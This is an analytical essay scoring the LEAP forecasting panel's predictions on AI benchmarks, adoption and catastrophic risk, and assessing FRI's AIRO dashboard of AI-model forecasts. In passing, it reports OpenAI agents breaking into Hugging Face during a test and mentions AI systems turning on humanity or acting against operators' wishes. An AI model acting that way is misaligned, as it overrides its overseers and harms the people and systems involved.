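A range of forecasts can be wide because experts disagree or because each expert is unsure. Murphy and colleagues separated these two causes. They fitted a smooth curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts to estimate the probability the expert gave to each possible outcome. They then combined the curves into one, which is equivalent to picking an expert at random and drawing an outcome from that expert's curve.

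The variance of this combined curve has two parts. If expert $i$ has a mean forecast $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and all $n$ experts count equally, then

$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The first sum measures how unsure the experts are individually, and the second measures how far apart their forecasts are. Suppose one expert has a mean forecast of 10% and another 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The individual part is 5² = 25. Each mean is 5 points from the average of 15%, so the disagreement part is also 25, half the total.

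Across all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variance in the panel's forecasts came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. On the share of work hours that AI would assist in 2030, the total standard deviation was 22 percentage points. The standard deviation was about 16 points within an individual expert's forecast and about 15 points between experts' mean forecasts.

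Even if the experts settled every disagreement through debate, most of the uncertainty would remain. If they all adopted the average view but stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%. But they disagree enough that we can distinguish them by their scores.

For the public, individual uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variance. Compared with the experts, members of the public are more certain of their own answers relative to how much they disagree with one another. They can't all be right, so some are probably overconfident.

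The exact split depends on the shape of the fitted curves. Forecasters gave FRI no estimates within the most extreme quarter of outcomes at either end, so the curves fill in those ranges by assumption. The combined curve also isn't necessarily a good forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that mixing individually well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a forecast that is not well calibrated.

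### Scoring the FrontierMath forecast

The first FrontierMath forecast was for the record score on 1 January 2026. The record was 19% when panel members answered in the summer of 2025 and rose to 29% that August, so it was at least 29% on 1 January.

Here are the median experts' answers, scored as if the record had stayed at 29%:

- The 25th percentile forecast was 23.3%, which is 5.7 points too low. The penalty is $0.25 \times 5.7 = 1.425$.
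- The 50th percentile forecast was 31%, or 2 points too high, which adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.
- The 75th percentile forecast was 41.3%, or 12.3 points too high, which adds $0.25 \times 12.3 = 3.075$.

The total is 5.5. The public's medians of 20%, 27% and 35% give a total of 4.75, which is better. But the ranking depends on what happened in the last weeks of the year:

| Record on 1 January 2026 | Experts' penalty | Public's penalty |
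| --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| 35% | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| 40% | 9.0 | 15.25 |

The experts did better than the other group if the record ended above 29.75%, less than one percentage point higher than when Murphy and colleagues published in November. A single question can therefore reverse the ranking of two groups because of one model's release date. Either way, 29% was within the experts' middle range, so their forecast was reasonable.

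The forecasts for later years look much worse. The median expert expected a score of 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the fourth tier, which is harder than the three tiers LEAP asked about. Unless the faulty answers in the original problems hold the official score down, both forecasts were almost certainly too low.

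### Two more benchmarks

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. In wave 4, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its "hard" problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure almost immediately, scoring 33% on one set of problems. FRI says that the question will resolve to at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets, so the 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low, which gives a penalty of at least 9.5.

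A reader of FRI's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2's lead over what AI could already do was therefore smaller than a jump from one problem to five suggests.

Luck could also have played some part. A model that can solve 14% of problems like these has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15 on a single attempt. But the question counts the best result from any model, so each new attempt adds another chance of a lucky score. Forecasters knew the rules and should have allowed for this, so the median forecast was still too low.

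The third test comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The stricter version of its measure requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. The record on that version was 1.5 hours when wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

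On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

The forecast looks low even without hindsight. It implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December, or about 3.2 times a year. In wave 1, a member wrote that METR's results implied growth of roughly 4 to 10 times a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate probably lay in that range. If the record had grown at 4 times a year from 8 May, it would have reached about 7.6 hours by the end of December, more than twice the forecast and close to the eight hours that the median expert expected in 2030. But progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, so the record could also have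 stalled.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The Mythos preview had already reached at least 16 hours on the looser 50% measure. If METR can no longer measure the best models, FRI may have to decide what to do with the later forecasts.

Like the underestimates in the 2022 tournament, these were mostly due to the rapid improvement of language models. Epoch AI found an overestimate in a different group's forecasts for 2025. The record on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 72% at the time of the survey. Many respondents expected it to reach about 90% by the end of the year, but it ended up nearer 80%. Some had reasoned that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing, an argument that would have helped LEAP's members on FrontierMath.

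### The Millennium Prize question

The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and a quarter gave 81% or more.

The optimists often cited Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and that the world would see the solution within a year or 18 months. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Sceptics cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

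In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim about Navier–Stokes, crediting a model it had not released. The next month it published 722 manuscripts from the same model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A company's claim does not resolve LEAP's question, which also depends on what outside mathematicians conclude about AI's contribution.

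If the claim holds up, the panel's score may depend on when FRI counts the problem as solved. Some members noted that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and that the only prize so far took more than seven. If FRI counts a solution as soon as mathematicians accept it, a 10% forecast for 2027 could receive a Brier score of 0.81. If it waits for the Clay institute, the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the same forecast will score 0.01. In that case, forecasters who gave low numbers because they thought AI couldn't do the mathematics would score as well as those who correctly allowed for the waiting period.

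### Outside the laboratory

Benchmark scores improve when a company releases a better model, but use of AI also depends on budgets, regulators and habits. A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath might therefore still be right about taxis and medicines.

The work-hours question should have been the first to be answered, because it included a forecast for 2025. The median expert said 4%, with a middle range of 2.5% to 6%. That was double the 2% baseline that members saw on the screen, but it represents no growth from the revised baseline of 4.1%. If use did double, the revised method would give about 8% for 2025, and the experts' penalty would be about 4.9, compared with 0.9 if the figure stayed at 4.1%. Most of that difference would come from the revision, and very little from the experts misunderstanding AI.

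Experts and superforecasters differ most clearly on the driverless-taxi question. Driverless taxis made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The number of rides would have to more than triple every year to reach the experts' forecast of 7% in 2027, and roughly double every year to reach the superforecasters' 2%.

Even some of the optimists' calculations support the superforecasters. One member, whom Murphy and colleagues quote as an example of a high forecast, assumed that the fleet of Waymo, the largest US operator, would keep growing 2.3 times a year. At that rate, Waymo would provide 1.4% of all rides at the start of 2028 and 18% three years later. The member then raised these numbers, mainly because Tesla might deploy several times as many cars as Waymo. If Tesla doesn't, the experts' 2027 forecast will probably be several times too high, but their forecast of 20% for 2030 could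 still be nearly right.

Drugs are slower still, as members pointed out that new medicines typically take about ten years to complete trials and approval, and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started the final phase of trials by the time of the survey. The answer for 2027 is quite possibly zero. In that case, the experts' median of 1.6% would have a penalty of 0.8 and the public's 2.5% a penalty of 1.25, so the experts, who were more cautious, would score better.

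Cautious forecasts look riskier for investment. One member calculated that investment would reach $242 billion in 2027 if it kept rising by the same number of dollars a year, and $360 billion if it kept rising by the same percentage. The median forecast was $200 billion, below both. Members who gave low forecasts often thought AI was in a bubble that would burst. That may yet happen, but judging by the median, the typical expert thought a slowdown more likely than not.

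The adoption questions therefore give no reason yet to say that the panel underestimates AI in general, but there is fairly good evidence that it underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks.

### The forecast about forecasting

In wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, FRI asked members when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on its ForecastBench benchmark. Superforecasters gave the earliest median date of any group, 2028.

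Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to that description. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, said that the full report contained qualifications that the summary had left out. Many superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark early for reasons that had little to do with skill:

- The superforecasters' score came from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and FRI has to adjust for differences in difficulty.
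- Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data counts for more than judgement.
- FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks, and one may eventually pass by luck. (The best score on LiveCodeBench Pro has the same weakness.)

Good Judgment is right that a person can expect an early date and think little of the achievement. Its complaint about FRI's summary is weaker, because FRI had noted just before the "bullish" sentence that people debate the milestone's significance. "Bullish" described the superforecasters' dates accurately, but it was a poor description of what they thought those dates meant.

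The forecast dates soon looked too late. In July 2026 FRI announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article whose author works with an AI forecasting company. Parity here means that the difference between them was not statistically significant. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

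The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants isn't necessarily the best forecaster, for the reasons Aldous gave. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a better comparison, between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, which runs the cup, and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

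By the summer of 2026, AI had therefore nearly caught up with the best human forecasters but had not clearly passed them. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 may turn out to be about right or somewhat late, and the experts' forecast of 2030 is probably too late. The superforecasters' forecast looks more accurate so far, on a subject they know especially well.

It is weaker evidence about forecasting in general. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that few of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that those tend to be the shortest-range ones. It is still unclear whether AI can match people on questions that take years to resolve and have little data behind them.

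### Did the panel learn anything?

Wave 8 repeated one question from wave 1, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Members divided 100% probability among the levels of a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans. FRI calculated each member's average level, weighted by the probabilities, so a member who put half on Level 7 and half on Level 8 would get 7.5.

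The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to each expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% in wave 1 to 53% in wave 8.

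Individual answers changed much more than the average did. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9, more than four times the experts' average rise. People often answer a vague question differently nine months later without having learned anything, so a change in one member's answer is poor evidence of learning.

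Random changes largely cancel out in the average, though, and its rise reflects a slight but real change in the group's view. With at least 204 experts and a standard deviation of 0.9, chance would typically move the average by about 0.06, and the actual rise was three times that. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 is also more than three times what chance would typically produce in a group of up to 60.

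Forecasters who revise their estimates haven't necessarily learned anything. A forecaster who uses evidence well wouldn't expect to raise her 2040 estimate later, because she would raise it now. When a whole group raises its estimates, its members must have thought the news since the summer of 2025 was more favourable to AI than they had expected. The benchmark results fit that explanation, since AI outperformed the forecasts.

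But other explanations are possible. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups may have drawn the same conclusion from the same news, or the superforecasters may have moved towards the experts because FRI publishes everyone's forecasts and arguments. The mood of a year in which AI was constantly in the news could also have influenced members. The public barely moved, though it presumably followed much of the same news, which is weak evidence against that last explanation.

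FRI will never score this question, so it can't use it to decide between these explanations. Repeating a question that it can score would help, such as the share of work hours in 2030. The second forecasts should be more accurate than the first whichever explanation is right, because members would have more information and be forecasting less far ahead. FRI would therefore have to check whether the members who revised most ended up closer to the truth than those who revised least.

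## What the panel said about AI catastrophe in 2026

In wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP's members about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, the question that had divided experts and superforecasters in 2022. The median expert gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were about half as high.

### The wording and the answers

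The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members how likely a catastrophe was, in the usual sense of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. It asked first about catastrophe from any cause, then about catastrophe directly caused by AI. Members gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also gave probabilities assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

FRI's summary of wave 9 doesn't give the number of respondents. It was probably about 264 or somewhat higher, because 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both wave 1 and wave 8, and wave 8 closed eight days before wave 9 opened. The summary also leaves out the public's median forecast for an AI catastrophe.

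The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians. The superforecasters' medians come from an account of a Bloomberg article on the Greek news site Insider.gr.

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
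| 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Members disagreed about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. According to Insider.gr, they mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, and an AI system that turns on humanity. One member thought losses on this scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Two members who expect the same engineered pandemic could therefore give very different answers if one attributes it to the AI and the other to the person who used it.

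All of these forecasts predate the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

### Slow and rapid progress

FRI's headline was that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. The median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 fit that ratio, but for 2030 the ratio is 12.5.

A larger ratio for 2030 makes sense because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, so in the slow world nobody has very capable AI before the deadline. By 2050 a slow start may have given way to fast progress, so the two worlds are more alike. Very small probabilities are also hard to state precisely. The ratio for 2030 would fall to 5 if the median for slow progress were 0.2% instead of 0.08%.

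The conditional figures contain a hint about how likely the experts think rapid progress is. A forecaster's overall probability $U$ should be the average of her probabilities under slow, moderate and rapid progress, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is. If she thinks moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, her chance of rapid progress, $r$, has a ceiling:

$$r \le \frac{U - S}{R - S}$$

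Here $S$ and $R$ are a forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. If she gave the median answers for 2030, she could consistently put the chance of rapid progress at no more than $(0.3 - 0.08)/(1 - 0.08)$, or 24%. The medians for 2050 give a limit of 25%. If she gave rapid progress a 20% chance, it would account for 0.2 of her 0.3 percentage points of risk by 2030, or two-thirds. This is only a rough check, because different people may have given each median.

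FRI also wrote that moving from the slow world to the rapid one "implies a five-fold increase" in risk. This reads as a claim that faster progress causes the increase, which the question can't establish. A world with rapid progress may also be one where companies are racing and governments have held back, and a panel member who imagines that world will include those dangers in her answer. Elsewhere in the same post, FRI says more carefully that the scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk.

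### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the estimate for 2100 is 15%.

FRI divided each member's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of any catastrophe. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. AI's 2% risk under slow progress therefore implies a total risk of a little under 7%. Subtracting the AI risk leaves about 5% for all other causes in both scenarios. Judging by these medians, the experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from pandemics or war, or much more exposed to catastrophes that AI doesn't directly cause.

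Members who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the routes without AI were dangerous enough by themselves.

### Smaller harms

FRI also asked whether, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come before 2035 as after, which implies about a one-in-three chance of one by then. Members most often expected the cause to be faults that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

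The superforecasters are more worried than the experts about a serious AI event but less worried about a catastrophe, so the two groups disagree mainly about how far the harm could grow. Every AI catastrophe would also count as a serious event. The experts' medians imply that about one in 31 worlds with a serious event by 2050 also has a catastrophe, compared with one in 80 for the superforecasters.

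The question's 50-death condition is far easier to meet than its $100 billion damage condition. In a later project, FRI treated 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 45,000 deaths. One bad transport accident could meet the 50-death condition.

The definition of a catastrophe can greatly change how alarmed experts appear. MIT's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. On current trends, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Losses just over $100 billion would meet that threshold but not FRI's, which requires over 800 million deaths. The MIT experts also specialise in assessing AI risk, unlike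 most LEAP members.

### Crime, government and democracy

Three other questions in wave 9 will produce evidence sooner. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $85 billion by 2031. Even the median forecast under rapid progress is below that trend, although the panel gave a 25% chance of losses of $93 billion or more in that scenario.

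Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. FRI did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

The median expert expected two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as now, and put the chance that two of the eight largest democracies would also become authoritarian at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid.

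### What a median leaves out

When the median is 2%, the average could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. It would be 1% if the lower half of the panel said 0% and the upper half said 2%, and 51% if the lower half said 2% and the upper half said 100%.

A worried minority can raise a panel's average forecast well above its median. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 25 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2%, 50 at 2%, 15 at 10% and 10 at 50%. The median is 2% and the average is about 7.6%. The ten most worried experts contribute 5 of those 7.6 points.

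Surveys of AI researchers show this kind of spread. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey on extinction or extreme disempowerment, so the average was between 9% and 34%.

Some people who work on AI safety give much higher probabilities than the panel does, even when the panel assumes rapid progress. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who sees a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gives a 5% chance of a much less severe event by 2050.

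The choice between the median and the average depends on how much weight extreme answers deserve. A government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the average, because it is estimating how many people might die. But a few badly overconfident people can determine the average. FRI's summary of wave 9 gives only medians for the catastrophe questions. Readers would learn far more from the 25th and 75th percentiles, which FRI has published for many other LEAP questions.

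### Why the gap is smaller than in 2022

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as likely as superforecasters did. In wave 9, the experts thought it was about twice as likely as superforecasters did.

| By 2100 | 2022 tournament | Wave 9, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 2.4% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 12% | 5% |
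| Catastrophe from any cause, experts | 20% | 10% |

Nearly all of the change is in the experts' answers. The superforecasters are a useful comparison group, since they qualify in much the same way as before and some are probably the same people. If new wording or a new format had lowered everyone's answers, the superforecasters' median should have fallen too, unless something else raised it by a similar amount.

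The wording changed little, because the threshold of 10% of humanity within five years is the same. The setting changed more, since participants in 2022 argued and revised their forecasts for months, while LEAP's members answered once. The later date can't explain much of the difference. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, being four years closer to 2100 would lower 12% to a little over 11%.

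The experts are also unlikely to have become less worried, since most of the evidence points the other way. LEAP's experts raised their estimates of AI's impact on society between wave 1 and wave 8. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of argument moved the worried group only from 25% to 20%. It would be surprising if the same experts had dropped from 12% to 5% while AI advanced faster than most of them expected.

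The superforecasters' estimate of AI catastrophe has hardly moved, which is harder to explain because they seem to expect advanced AI sooner. In 2022 their median date for advanced AI was 2060, and in 2026 their median date for the panel to agree that AGI exists was 2047, though the definitions differ. When the tournament's organisers asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their estimates of extinction risk rose more than fourfold. They may have become more confident that people will manage the technology, or they may start from a low figure for catastrophe and adjust it very little.

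The remaining possible explanation is the choice of experts. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many studied catastrophic risks for a living. FRI chose LEAP's experts for their prominence and weights the results so that those with ties to the movement count for about 12%. The two measures differ, but suppose the share really fell by 30 percentage points. To explain the whole fall in the estimate for AI catastrophe, from 12% to 5%, experts with ties to effective altruism would have to give estimates nearly twenty times as high as other experts do. That seems too large a difference for this one characteristic, though it could easily explain part of the fall. The experts' estimate for catastrophe from any cause also halved, which suggests that the 2022 group was more worried about disasters in general.

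Chance may also have played a large part, because the tournament had only 30 AI experts. If their answers were as spread out as those in the December 2024 survey, where one standard deviation is about a factor of ten, the median of 30 people would have a 95% range of roughly 4% to 35%. A true median of 5% among such experts in 2022 would fall within that range.

So the narrower gap probably reflects who the experts were more than any agreement between the two groups. FRI could test this by asking the same LEAP members the question again in 2027, and by comparing the answers of anyone who took part in both projects.

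### A forecast that AI models update every week

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. *AIRO* (2026) describes a weekly process in which each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

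FRI uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's summary of many benchmark results, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the median of their answers.

| | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
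| AI catastrophe within 12 months | 0.01% | Not published |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the middle two answers averaged 6% and each fell between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was far lower. The four models come from two companies and draw on much the same web pages, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people.

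AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, at several levels of damage. Harford sees this as an advantage, because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. Each model also forecasts the top score on Epoch's index six months ahead, then estimates the risks if the score turns out higher or lower. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the ensemble's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

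### How good the forecasting models are

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) main argument for trusting AIRO is that AI systems have caught up with skilled people on short-run questions. In its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the best system came from Cassi AI. A test for a difference in accuracy between that system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

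Metaculus' contests between professionals and AI systems also show the gap closing. The professionals' lead had shrunk to 1.25 points per question in early 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, and it almost vanished in the summer. That was sooner than Alexander expected in July, when he thought, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that parity was about six months away. These contests are better evidence than the many papers that test AI on past events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such work, those papers are hard to trust because information about the outcomes often leaks into the tests.

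Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company again objects that the superforecasters' scores date from 2024, and adds that the forecasters mostly worked alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the result, but FRI also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's better objection is that models may be copying market prices. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current price. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw.

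Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much forecasters improved on the price they had seen. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating that price. After a correction for multiple testing, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

Dominus also compared FRI's simplest set-ups with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models have no tools, whereas AIRO's can search the web and would probably do better without a price than they did. Still, the result shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on a price that other people have already set.

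There is no deep market on whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2100. The nearest substitutes are published estimates, which AIRO's models can find online. AIRO's forecasts of 12.3% for an AI catastrophe and 19% for any catastrophe are close to the 12% and 20% that experts gave in the 2022 tournament. This may be a coincidence, but if the models are partly repeating old surveys, AIRO is less independent than it appears. FRI could test for this by blocking the models' access to published risk estimates and seeing whether their answers change, although many of those estimates will have been in the models' training data.

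Also, only particular systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi's system combines several models with its own search and filtering steps, and it is not among AIRO's four models. Even if AIRO's models are as accurate as superforecasters on short-run questions, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is nearly seven times the superforecasters'. Some of that difference may come from the summer's events, which happened after the superforecasters answered. Equal accuracy on short-run questions would not explain the rest.

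*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI, unlike most forecasts, do not come from any validated model or method, and that putting a number on a guess misleads policymakers. Narayanan advises LEAP and calls it extremely valuable, because he objects to forecasts of existential risk and not to forecasting as such. The objection applies to AIRO's long-range figures at least as strongly as to the panel's, since the models' written rationales do not show that their method works over decades.

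AIRO may be more useful for tracking changes. Four models can answer the same questions every week, which no human panel would do, and a jump in their estimates after an incident could be an early sign of an important change. A few weeks after the launch, Harford reported that AIRO's figure for 2050 had fallen from 6% to under 5%.

Such movements are hard to interpret because FRI replaces a model whenever a higher-scoring one becomes eligible. If a new model forecasting 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to around 7% without any new evidence about the world. Attrition causes the same problem in a human panel. FRI could solve it more easily here by running the outgoing model alongside its replacement for a few months and reporting the change within each model separately.

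## What scores due in 2027 and 2030 could show about catastrophe forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their worry about long-run risks when it scored its 2022 tournament. Murphy and colleagues plan to check for a link again with "significantly more precision" as LEAP's questions resolve in 2027 and 2030.

Anyone who uses the result to judge LEAP's catastrophe estimates has to accept that scores show who forecasts AI better and that this skill carries over to forecasting catastrophe. A reader could easily accept the first claim but doubt the second.

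FRI can't score the many questions about the end of 2027 until early 2028, and it has committed to running the panel only until mid-2028. That may leave it just a few months to ask new questions of the members who did well. Scores on the questions about the end of 2030 will arrive in 2031, perhaps after the panel has closed.

### Why FRI can't score the catastrophe forecasts themselves

In wave 9, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, or 1% if progress is rapid. The table scores two hypothetical members who gave these numbers as unconditional forecasts. It uses the Brier score and the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

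| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 | 0.003 | 5.81 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |

If no catastrophe happens, the two Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001. On an ordinary question, forecasting 51% instead of 50% for an event that happens improves the score by about a hundred times as much.

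If no catastrophe happens, the two members' log scores will differ by only 0.007. FRI would need more than 400 separate periods of this length without a catastrophe, or nearly 2,000 years, to favour the lower forecast at odds of 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the member who said 1%, but only by 3.3 to 1.

### How many questions it takes to tell two groups apart

On ordinary questions evidence builds up much faster. Suppose one group gives each event a 70% chance, another gives it 50%, and 70% is right, so that seven in ten of the events happen. Each event that happens favours the first group by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 to 1. Each one that doesn't happen favours the other group by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 to 1. Odds from independent questions multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which statisticians measure in nats. The average question then favours the first group by

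$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

Odds of 20 to 1 are 3.0 nats, so they take about 36 questions.

| Right forecast | Rival forecast | Nats per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | about 36 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | about 150 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.005 | about 600 |

These are averages, so the less accurate group could still score better by luck. If one group forecast 70% and the other 50% on each of 36 questions, that would happen about one time in ten.

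Questions that ask for a quantity can be more informative than yes/no questions. The median expert expected AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. That 8-point gap is about half the standard deviation of a typical expert's own forecast. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of that width and the experts' were centred correctly, the experts' expected lead in log score would be 0.125 nats per question, and 24 such questions would be enough to tell the two groups' forecasts apart.

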